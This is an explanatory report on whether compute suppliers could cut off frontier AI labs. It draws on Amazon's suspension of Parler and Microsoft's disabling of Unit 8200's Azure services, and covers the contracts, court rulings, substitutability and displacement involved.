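# Technology providers cutting off customers as a precedent for withdrawing compute from AI labs

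## What is compute withdrawal, and why are earlier cut-offs cited as precedents?

Compute withdrawal is a supplier's decision to stop providing computing power, or the chips that produce it, to a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). In the simplest case, a cloud company, which rents computers to customers over the internet, concludes that an AI lab it serves is taking unacceptable risks, perhaps by training a system that the lab cannot reliably control. No court or regulator has ordered the cloud company to act, so it has to decide for itself whether to end the contract.

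Suppliers have made roughly similar decisions about other customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021, and in 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit. These cut-offs count as precedents because each company objected to how a customer was using its service and acted without a government order. How far the comparison holds for AI labs depends on what they buy, from whom, and who else sells it.

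### What labs rent, and why

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines compute as the specialised chips, data centres and power that a developer needs to train AI models and run them for customers. Compute is the largest expense for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is one of the few "frontier labs", the companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI systems. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion.

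A model is a very large set of numbers. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, passing text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model, called inference, uses those numbers to answer users' requests, so the load rises and falls with demand. A lab that loses its training capacity can keep selling its current model but will be late with the next one, while a lab that loses its inference capacity has to turn users away and loses income at once. Since most AI chips can do both jobs, a lab that loses only part of its capacity can choose which job to cut back. If a supplier withdraws some chips to stop a dangerous training run, the lab may ration its users' access instead.

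Some labs buy and house many of these chips themselves, but renting is common. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because the upfront cost is large and the economies of scale are strong. A company that already runs big data centres has the land, power, cooling and network connections, and can operate tens of thousands of chips more cheaply than a newcomer. Most providers are either hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or neoclouds, which are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips.

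Some labs don't rely on an outside cloud company that could cut them off. Google DeepMind, for example, trains on machines owned by its parent company, Google. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested also counting such in-house capacity as "compute provision" so that record-keeping rules would cover it. This makes sense for regulation but does little to make withdrawal possible, because Google is unlikely to cut off its own lab. Only a firm further up the supply chain could withdraw anything from Google.

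Anthropic, by contrast, rents large amounts of compute from several suppliers. According to its October 2026 IPO prospectus, it must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It also has a deal with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, that runs into 2029 and is worth up to $120.5 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treated these commitments as a danger to Anthropic, whose own customers can leave at any time. A cloud company that dropped Anthropic would lose one of its largest contracts, and Amazon and Google would also damage a business in which they have invested about $18 billion and $23 billion respectively. These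 companies also resell Claude and build models that compete with it, so an observer could not easily tell whether a supplier had cut Anthropic off for safety reasons or to help its own products.

### The layers of supply

The cloud company comes late in a chain of suppliers. In order, the layers are:

1. Chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.
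2. Chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most advanced AI chips, to other companies' designs.
3. Memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.
4. Chip designers. Nvidia designs and sells the most widely used AI chips, while Google designs its own, called tensor processing units.
5. Cloud companies. Hyperscalers and neoclouds install the chips in data centres and rent out their use.
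6. Power. Utilities and generators supply the electricity, without which the rest is idle.

Anthropic named several of these layers among the risks in its prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* listed Anthropic's dependence on TSMC, on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure, and on access to electricity and water.

This list simplifies the industry. A neocloud often rents its building from a data-centre landlord, who can evict it. The chips may also belong to a company that exists only to own them. In one type of deal, such a company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion. The lenders and guarantors benefit from keeping the chips in paid use, whoever the user is.

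A company further up the supply chain can also affect customers it doesn't sell to directly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covered a report that Nvidia had told cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia approved. Nvidia denied having paused the initiative, and the claim about approved customers rests on that report. If it is accurate, a chip designer could in principle keep a lab out of many clouds at once. But control this far up the chain is less precise. Heim and colleagues preferred controls applied through cloud companies to controls on chip exports because a cloud company can restrict a single customer or use and reverse the decision later, whereas a chip is hard to recover once sold.

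### Forms of cut-off

A cut-off is a supplier's decision to stop serving a customer, fully or partly, temporarily or permanently. Cut-offs differ most in what the customer still has afterward.

| Form | What happens | What the lab still has |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The supplier stops service for a time, often while it investigates | The contract, and a way back |
| Disabling some services | The supplier switches off certain products or tasks, or reduces capacity | The rest of its account |
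| Termination | The supplier ends the contract, usually after a notice period | Service until the notice runs out |
| Non-renewal | The supplier lets the contract lapse on its end date | Full service until that date |
| Refusal to sell | The supplier declines to provide new chips or extra capacity | Everything that it already has |
| Government order | A state forbids suppliers to serve the customer | Suppliers beyond that state's reach |

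Suppliers can impose the milder forms of withdrawal quickly and reverse them easily. Heim and colleagues described how a cloud company could slow a customer's access or stop a single suspect task, much as a bank holds a payment while it makes enquiries. They judged in 2024 that providers could easily shut off a whole account, and already did so, but could not single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. A partial cut-off aimed at one dangerous model would therefore need the lab's cooperation, or would have to cut off much else as well.

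Termination gives the customer time to prepare. When SpaceX first agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic in May 2026, for $1.25 billion a month, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Ninety days is long enough for a lab to copy its models elsewhere, finish some of its work and look for another supplier.

Non-renewal breaks no contract, but it can be very slow. If SpaceX or Amazon objected to Anthropic's conduct today and waited for the present commitments to expire, SpaceX would wait until 2029 and Amazon until 2036. Refusing to sell more compute may affect a lab in a growing market sooner, even though the lab keeps all the compute it has. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and a lab whose capacity stood still while its rivals'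 grew at that rate would soon fall behind.

A government order differs from a cloud company's own decision to drop a lab because it binds every supplier under that state's law, so the lab can't simply move to a competitor that is also covered. The distinction can blur, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce put Megaspeed and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. By the next day the landlord DayOne had begun telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which rented 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity, within 90 days. This account is second-hand, from Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. On that account, the listing prompted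 DayOne's decision, but DayOne also had its own motive, because it hoped to revive a postponed share sale and investors wanted no link to Megaspeed.

Where no government is involved, a supplier usually relies on its acceptable use policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do with the service. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies add conditions on safe AI development to their terms and enforce them themselves. They also pointed to industries in which private firms already act as gatekeepers. Airlines must refuse boarding to some passengers, and banks must check their customers and act against illicit payments. The law sets these duties, and the rules about when to refuse are fairly settled. The Amazon and Microsoft cases more closely match a cloud company acting alone against a lab, because those suppliers also had to judge for themselves what counted as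 a breach.

### Replacement and displacement

A supplier can carry out a cut-off exactly as intended without reducing harm. The customer may obtain the same capacity from another supplier (replacement), or other developers may take up the capacity that the cut-off freed (displacement). Either can occur without the other.

Suppose a cloud company stops renting 50,000 chips to a lab. In replacement without displacement, the lab moves to another company that has 50,000 idle chips, and the first company's chips may go unused for a while. In displacement without replacement, no one has chips to spare, so the lab has to shrink, but the cloud company has other buyers waiting and the same chips are soon training a rival's model. Both can also happen together, when the lab outbids another customer for scarce capacity and that customer rents the chips the lab left behind. The two customers have then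 only swapped providers.

A chip shortage makes replacement harder but displacement more certain, and a glut does the reverse, so a supplier cannot count on the market to prevent both.

Evidence from late 2026 points to a shortage of compute, with some signs of strain among providers. Neoclouds' share prices were falling when Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, asked specialists what customers should do if their provider collapsed. Greg Clark of the IT services firm GDT warned customers not to assume they could find capacity elsewhere, since it was "very difficult to find capacity these days". Mark McDonald of the research firm Gartner said that someone would buy a failed neocloud's chips and buildings and probably reprice them. Both men were talking about ordinary business customers. A frontier lab needs far more chips but can also pay far more for them. In the Megaspeed affair,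 another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from a Malaysian site months before DayOne acted, and gave its place to a different company, Zenlayer.

Substitutability is how easily a customer can replace a supplier, in terms of speed, cost and completeness. A lab that recovers four-fifths of its capacity after six months at a higher price has only partly replaced its supplier, and the delay may matter more than the missing fifth. Earlier cut-offs are an uncertain guide to substitutability for AI labs, because a website can run on ordinary servers that many companies rent out, whereas a frontier lab needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Displacement, the use of the freed capacity by other customers, also mattered less in those cases, because hardly anyone minds who next rents a website's old servers. A lab that is cut off frees the computing capacity its competitors most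 want, and any effect on total risk depends on what they do with it.

A supplier with doubts about a customer can try other measures before cutting it off. The best-known international standard on the matter, the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, covers companies linked to harm through a customer or other business partner. Under Principle 19, such a company should first use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the harmful conduct. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, for example by offering incentives or acting with others. If this fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the severity of the abuse, the importance of the relationship to the company, and any harm to human rights that leaving would cause. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce it, and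 should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection.

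## On what grounds did Amazon cut off Parler and Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit?

Amazon and Microsoft both justified their cut-offs by citing their own terms of service. Amazon objected to posts on Parler that called for violence, and Microsoft objected to signs that an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. Amazon could read the posts, while Microsoft never looked at the unit's files. Amazon took Parler offline completely, whereas Microsoft switched off only some of the services it sold to the Israeli Ministry of Defense.

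### From the first warning to Parler's suspension

Parler started in 2018 and attracted American conservatives who found Twitter too restrictive. It removed as few posts as it could. Users reported offending posts, and a "jury" of trained members voted on whether to take them down. In June 2018 Parler became a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by accepting the AWS customer agreement.

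Amazon Web Services (2021) gave its version of the dispute in a court filing of 12 January 2021. In mid-November 2020 it received reports that Parler was hosting threats of violence. On 17 November it sent Parler two examples and asked whether such posts broke Parler's rules and how Parler dealt with them. Parler replied two days later that it had referred one of them to its "regular contact for investigation". Over the next seven weeks Amazon reported more than 100 further posts to Parler's chief policy officer, including calls to assassinate liberal leaders, shoot police officers and hang named officials. Parler maintained that it took down what Amazon flagged, but Amazon said Parler did so late or only after several reminders.

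John Matze (2021), Parler's chief executive, swore in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion* that until 8 January 2021 Amazon had given no sign that it considered Parler's moderation a breach of contract. He said Amazon had known from the start that Parler reviewed posts only after publication, had offered in September 2020 to finance Parler through a programme for start-ups, and was still trying to sell it more services in mid-December.

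An email that Matze attached to his declaration partly supports each side. On 16 December an Amazon account manager wrote to summarise the previous day's call. Most of the email answers technical questions, but the manager also acknowledged Parler's concern about an abuse report and mentioned once receiving more than a dozen such reports a day for another customer. Amazon had therefore raised the violent posts with Parler well before January, which weakens Matze's claim of surprise. But the manager treated abuse reports as a routine nuisance and did not hint that Parler might lose its account. Amazon quoted no threat of suspension from before January in its court filing.

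On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and many of his followers moved to Parler, whose software began to fail under the load. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores on 8 and 9 January. On a call with Amazon during those two days, Matze disclosed a backlog of 26,000 reported posts. He later said that the reports had piled up within seven hours on the evening of 8 January and that Parler had cut the backlog to under 1,000 by 13 January.

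Amazon announced its decision on Saturday 9 January in an email to Parler's chief policy officer, which BuzzFeed News obtained and printed in full. Amazon counted 98 reported posts that encouraged violence and wrote that the number of such posts was growing. It complained that Parler was slow to remove them and had left many in place. That morning, Parler had proposed using volunteers to search for violent posts more actively, but Amazon did not believe they could keep up. Amazon said it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, which gave Parler about a day and a half. It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere.

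Matze tried again on a call shortly before the deadline, offering to have software screen posts before publication and suggesting that Parler buy Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition product, to do it. He said the AWS team insisted that the break was final. Parler went offline during the night of 10–11 January. Two days later, Matze complained that Parler could not access its own data to check Amazon's allegations about its users.

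Amazon had known about posts of this kind since November, so the posts alone do not explain the timing. Amazon pointed to the riot and the rapid growth in violent posts after it. Matze suspected that Amazon wanted to deny Trump a platform, since he had told the company that Trump might join under a pseudonym. Amazon also faced pressure from its staff. BuzzFeed News reported that employees had publicly called for a ban and filed internal complaints, and that a petition had drawn thousands of signatures. These explanations could all be true, since a company can have sound contractual grounds and still act on them only when its inaction becomes embarrassing.

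### The terms Amazon relied on

Section 4.2 of the customer agreement required Parler to ensure that neither its content nor anything its users did with the service violated Amazon's policies. Section 4.5 required it to suspend access immediately to any content it learned was in violation. One of those policies, the acceptable use policy, banned "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use, including content that was abusive, obscene or "otherwise objectionable".

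Section 6 of the agreement allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determined that the customer was in breach, or that the customer's use posed a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Section 7.2(b)(i) allowed either side to terminate the agreement if the other side committed a material breach and did not correct it within 30 days of being notified. Section 7.2(b)(ii) allowed Amazon to terminate immediately, with no time for correction, whenever it had the right to suspend.

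Together, these clauses meant that the 30-day waiting period gave Parler almost no protection. Any breach gave Amazon the right to suspend, and that right allowed it to terminate at once. The waiting period therefore mattered mainly to a customer who wanted to leave because of a breach by Amazon.

Two lawyers disagreed about whether this was fair in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Venkat, who wrote the main commentary, thought a 30-day clause should bind both parties unless there were special circumstances, though he accepted that Amazon could suspend service immediately. Goldman considered such terms standard among web hosts and blamed Parler for depending on a single supplier for an essential service.

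### Why the court refused to restore Parler

Parler sued on 11 January and asked the federal court in Seattle to order Amazon to restore its service. It first sought the order without notifying Amazon, but Judge Barbara Rothstein did not allow this. After written arguments and a hearing on 14 January, both sides agreed to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case proceeds.

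To win a preliminary injunction, Parler had to show that it was likely to win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states also accept a somewhat weaker case on the merits if it raises serious questions and the hardship falls much more heavily on the party seeking the injunction. Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) addresses Parler's three claims in turn.

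Parler claimed that Amazon had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler alleged that Amazon had cut it off to protect Twitter, a Parler competitor that had signed a hosting contract with Amazon in December and carried equally violent posts. The claim required proof of an agreement between Amazon and Twitter, and Parler offered none. An Amazon executive swore that, to the executive's knowledge, the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler's comparison with Twitter also failed because Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main feed and so had no Twitter posts to take offline.

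Amazon cut off Parler on the ground that it had breached its contract. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to correct any breach, but Judge Rothstein replied that Parler had ignored the next clause, which allowed termination "immediately upon notice". Parler had not denied that posts on its site broke the acceptable use policy, and complained only about the lack of warning and of time to fix the problem. Amazon insisted that it had suspended the account, not terminated it, but Rothstein saw no need to decide which, because a breach entitled Amazon to do either.

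**Tortious interference** is the legal wrong of deliberately disrupting someone else's business relationships. In Washington State the claimant must show that a relationship or a reasonable expectation of one existed, that the defendant knew about it and intentionally caused it to end, that the defendant had an improper purpose or used improper means, and that damage followed. Using a contractual right in good faith is not improper. Amazon appeared to have such a right, and Parler offered only speculation about Amazon's motives, so this claim failed largely for the same reason as the contract claim.

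Rothstein could have stopped there, but she considered the other requirements because of the gravity of the case. Parler said it faced extinction. She accepted that the threat of going out of business can count as irreparable harm, but she did not decide whether Parler was likely to fail, and she noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of its loss. With the riot only two weeks past, she rejected any suggestion that forcing Amazon to host incitement to violence would serve the public interest.

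### What the ruling left open

The preliminary ruling was a prediction of how the case would turn out, made before either side could demand documents from the other. Rothstein stated that she was not dismissing Parler's claims. The ruling also left several legal questions undecided. Parler did not rely on the First Amendment, because its protection of free speech restrains governments and not private companies. Amazon had argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith, barred the antitrust and interference claims, but the order does not mention that defence.

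The contract ruling also relied heavily on Parler's failure to deny the breach. Rothstein therefore had no reason to consider how much evidence a cloud company needs before it declares a customer in breach, or whether a court may second-guess its judgement. An AI lab accused of reckless training would very likely dispute the accusation, and there would be no public posts to settle it, so the Parler order would help the lab's supplier less. The supplier might still argue that section 6 depends on what Amazon "determines", but the order did not test that argument against a customer who contested the facts.

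On 2 March 2021 Parler withdrew the federal case without prejudice, keeping the right to sue again, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services*. The same day it sued Amazon in a Washington state court for defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. Amazon moved that suit to federal court the next day. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, so the two sides spent months arguing about whether a trust's stake in Parler made the company, like Amazon, a citizen of Delaware. In September Rothstein sent the case back to King County Superior Court, a state court in Seattle, as The Chronicle reported.

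Eight months after the cut-off, the parties had settled only which court would hear the case, and no judge had made a final decision on whether Amazon had broken its contract. For Parler, the court's refusal in January to grant an injunction mattered most. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) quotes Parler's argument that "the longer Parler lies dead, the harder it will be to resuscitate". A customer that cannot get a quick injunction has to survive without the service, however strong its claim to damages. A lab that lost the chips for a training run would have the same problem.

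### Microsoft's two reviews

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, similar in role to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft's dispute over the unit began with broader reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. According to a summary by SC Media, the Associated Press had reported that the Ministry of Defense relied heavily on Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and feed AI systems tied to airstrikes.

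Microsoft (2025) responded to such reports on 15 May. It had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. After interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own machines, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

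On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported in a joint investigation that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. According to ComplexDiscovery, sources in the unit said that the system could handle "a million calls an hour" and that the army used the recordings to plan operations. Much of the story relied on anonymous sources, including Microsoft employees and Israeli officials. The ministry denied that Microsoft was working with it on storing or processing data.

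Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. It acknowledged that the new allegations were more precise than the earlier ones. Before it knew whether the customer had broken its standard terms, Microsoft said that they prohibited storing civilians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. He said the review had followed two principles, that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that it does not read its customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers therefore used only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents,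 emails and chat messages. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Records like these can show how much storage a customer bought, and where, but not that the stored files were recordings of phone calls. Smith acknowledged this gap when he thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. The May review, which found nothing wrong, was limited by what Microsoft could look at and perhaps also by where it thought to look. The later review found a problem after journalists had described a particular unit and a particular use.

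Press accounts made the finding sound firmer than Smith did. SC Media reported that the review had "confirmed" mass surveillance, and Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reported that Microsoft said the blocked accounts had breached its terms of use. Smith wrote of supporting evidence and of steps to "ensure compliance with our terms of service", and the review was still under way. He acted on a well-founded suspicion, a lower standard than Amazon had met with Parler. A cloud company that promised an AI lab the same privacy might also have to act on a well-founded suspicion.

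### What Microsoft switched off

Smith wrote that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified ministry subscriptions and their services, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit or the products, or give the number of subscriptions. The National (2025) reported that the Guardian had identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft had informed the ministry and reviewed the decision with it, but Smith did not mention a notice period or any chance to correct the problem first.

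Smith added that the cut-off did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft had said in May that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and Smith did not announce a general end to any of these. He gave surveillance as his only ground for acting and did not return to the question of airstrikes, on which the May review had cleared the company.

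Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned for Microsoft to go much further and end its work with the Israeli military. In May one of the group's members, the engineer Joe Lopez, interrupted a keynote speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft fired him. In August protesters entered the company's headquarters and, according to Globes, stormed Smith's office. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025) reported that Microsoft had dismissed at least five people by late September. The group welcomed the cut-off as "significant and unprecedented" but objected that it covered only a few services to one unit, while "the vast majority" of the contract remained in place.

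Amnesty International (2025) also welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. It called on other cloud providers to suspend sales that contributed to Israeli crimes under international law. Globes, by contrast, warned that losing the system could harm Israel's security because the army used it to listen for plans of attacks.

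The campaigners' description of the scope is fair, since nothing in Smith's statement contradicts it. Employees who wanted Microsoft to stop supporting the war had reason to be disappointed by the narrow scope, but the terms Microsoft invoked concerned one kind of use, and Microsoft aimed the cut-off at that use. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, was less generous and thought companies like Microsoft were doing the minimum to avoid boycotts and sanctions.

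Microsoft was able to limit its cutoff to the suspected work because that work ran in identifiable subscriptions. The Guardian had described a "customized and segregated area" within Azure. A cloud company could cut off an AI lab's training runs in the same way only if the lab kept them in separate subscriptions.

Microsoft's terms also left it a great deal of discretion. In May it had summarised them as forbidding any use of its cloud and AI services that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". A military customer could hardly comply with that rule if Microsoft applied it literally. Amazon's ban on "otherwise objectionable" content is just as broad. Such rules give a supplier grounds to drop almost any controversial customer, so they do little to explain why it dropped a particular one. The explanation has to come from how the supplier judged the facts and what pressure it faced.

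### Project Nimbus

Microsoft described its dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense as "a standard commercial relationship", so its ordinary acceptable use policy applied. Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, may work differently. Microsoft lost the Ministry of Finance's tender for that contract to Amazon and Google. It challenged the result in court but later withdrew the challenge, according to Globes.

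Press reports describe a clause in the Nimbus contract that bars Amazon and Google from restricting how the Israeli government uses their services. If they are accurate, neither company could do what Microsoft did without breaking the contract, however strong its evidence. Amazon's contract with Parler, by contrast, allowed it to stop service immediately if it found a breach. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was planning to move some of its call data to Amazon's cloud.

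The difference comes from bargaining power. Parler accepted AWS's terms, while a government buying for all its ministries can demand its own. A frontier lab is closer to the government's position. Anthropic, which has promised Amazon $110 billion, can negotiate what counts as misuse, who decides, and how long Amazon must wait before acting. Amazon's right to cut off Parler within two days is therefore weak evidence that it could do the same to Anthropic.

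Neither cut-off cost the supplier much. Parler was paying Amazon more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News, or about $3.6 million a year. Amazon's cloud business was earning tens of billions a year at the time. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages roughly $11 billion a year, about 3,000 times what Parler paid. ComplexDiscovery reported that internal documents projected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from the Unit 8200 arrangement. Even $200 million a year would be less than a tenth of one per cent of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft also kept its other business with Israel's defence ministry.

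| | Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Microsoft and Unit 8200, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Violent posts, which Amazon had been reporting since November 2020, and the Capitol riot | A report by the Guardian and its partners, after months of employee protest |
| Evidence | Public posts that Amazon could read, and Parler's admitted backlog of 26,000 reports | Microsoft's own business records and press reports, with no access to the customer's files |
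| Contractual ground | Breach of the customer agreement and acceptable use policy, which Parler did not deny | Standard terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians; the ministry denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it |
| Notice | About a day and a half, after seven weeks of complaints about posts | Microsoft informed the ministry but announced no notice period |
| Scope | The whole account | Specified storage and AI subscriptions of one unit |
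| Customer's share of the provider's revenue | More than $300,000 a month, a tiny fraction of Amazon's cloud revenue | A projected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's revenue |

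## Did the cut-off customers stop, or did they move?

The cut-off customers moved. Parler came back online with a new host after five weeks, and Unit 8200 reportedly took its recordings off Microsoft's servers before Microsoft had switched anything off. Both lost something in the process, as did Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that about ten companies tried to push off the internet in 2022. These losses matter more for compute withdrawal than the customers' survival, because a lab in the middle of a training run may care a great deal about losing a few weeks.

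### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler went down on the night of 10–11 January 2021. According to Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021), part of the site was back by 20 January, reportedly with technical support from a Russian company, but it lacked its earlier functions and nobody outside Parler knew who would eventually host it. The social network returned on 15 February, The New York Times (2021) reported.

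Parler's new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (Turton, 2021) quoted SkySilk's chief executive as saying that the company did not condone hate but defended "the right to private judgment". The servers appeared to be in a building run by another firm, QuadraNet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Parler returns*. Benzinga's *Parler Back Online With SkySilk's Web Hosting* relayed a report that a company called CloudRoute was also involved, and that Parler had replaced Amazon's services with Ceph, free software that combines ordinary servers into one storage system. Parler therefore needed only ordinary servers and a host willing to accept the publicity.

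Parler came back online with a new web host, but posts from before the cut-off were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021). Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores. The Christian Science Monitor's *Parler is relaunching* reported that the site would return under an interim chief executive, Mark Meckler, with access for existing users in the first week and for new users a week later.

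Parler also came back with stricter moderation. The relaunched service used software and human moderators to look for violent posts, which was close to what Matze had offered Amazon in January, when Amazon turned him down. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts from before and after Parler tightened its rules and found a statistically significant fall in all its measures of abusive language. Users shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles but more links to sources of doubtful reliability. Some of the improvement may have come from users leaving for sites they preferred, although existing users also became less toxic. The cut-off may have achieved part of what Amazon had asked for, but Apple and Google had removed the app for the same reason, and Parler needed to satisfy them too.

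### Where Parler's users went

Amazon's decision stopped activity on Parler for a while. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, tested whether it also reduced the use of fringe social media overall. They used records from August 2020 to June 2021 from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their internet use. One panel had 76,677 American desktop users and the other 36,028 mobile users. Earlier studies had mostly counted posts on one or two platforms, whereas the Nielsen panels also captured people who only read, and covered eleven lightly moderated services that the researchers classed as "fringe", including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and Parler itself.

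Total use of these services was higher while Parler was offline than before. That alone does not show that the cut-off backfired, because the Capitol riot had drawn attention to all of them. The researchers therefore compared two groups of panel members. One consisted of 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The other consisted of 652 people who had spent more than three minutes on other fringe services that month and less than three on Parler. The researchers matched the groups on social background and earlier activity, and estimated this equation:

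*Y<sub>it</sub> = γP<sub>t</sub> + λT<sub>i</sub> + δP<sub>t</sub>T<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>*

*Y* records whether person *i* visited the services in question on day *t*. *P* is 1 on days after the cut-off and 0 before it, *T* is 1 for Parler users and 0 for the comparison group, and *ε* is the error. The coefficient *γ* measures the change common to both groups, such as any caused by excitement after the riot, and *λ* measures any pre-existing difference between them. *δ* measures the extra change among Parler users, which the researchers attributed to the cut-off.

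| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe services | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe services, Parler included | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because someone who visits both Parler and Gab on the same day counts once in the total. Use of mainstream sites such as YouTube and Twitter hardly changed.

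The method assumes that, without the cut-off, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups did move in parallel during December, but the assumption could still fail for January. Twitter banned Trump three days before Parler went down, and Parler's users may have been more likely than the comparison group to look for him elsewhere. If so, the estimate for other services is too high. A smaller problem is that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues date Parler's return to 25 February, ten days later than the press did, so their window probably includes some days when existing users could log in again. Neither problem is enough to show that the cut-off made Parler's users give up fringe sites. A modest fall is still possible, because a result that is not statistically significant does not prove there was no effect, and the study measured visits but not what people read.

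Banning individuals may work better than banning platforms. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found what its title states, and cited the Parler result as evidence that removing a whole fringe platform may not be effective. A plausible reason is that Parler's rivals offered nearly the same thing to the same people, whereas an influencer's followers have no exact substitute for that person. An AI lab that lost its inference capacity would be closer to Parler, because its users could send the same requests to a rival's model.

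### Several companies against one forum

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that companies act against several fringe platforms at once. In the campaign against Kiwi Farms, many suppliers instead dropped the same customer.

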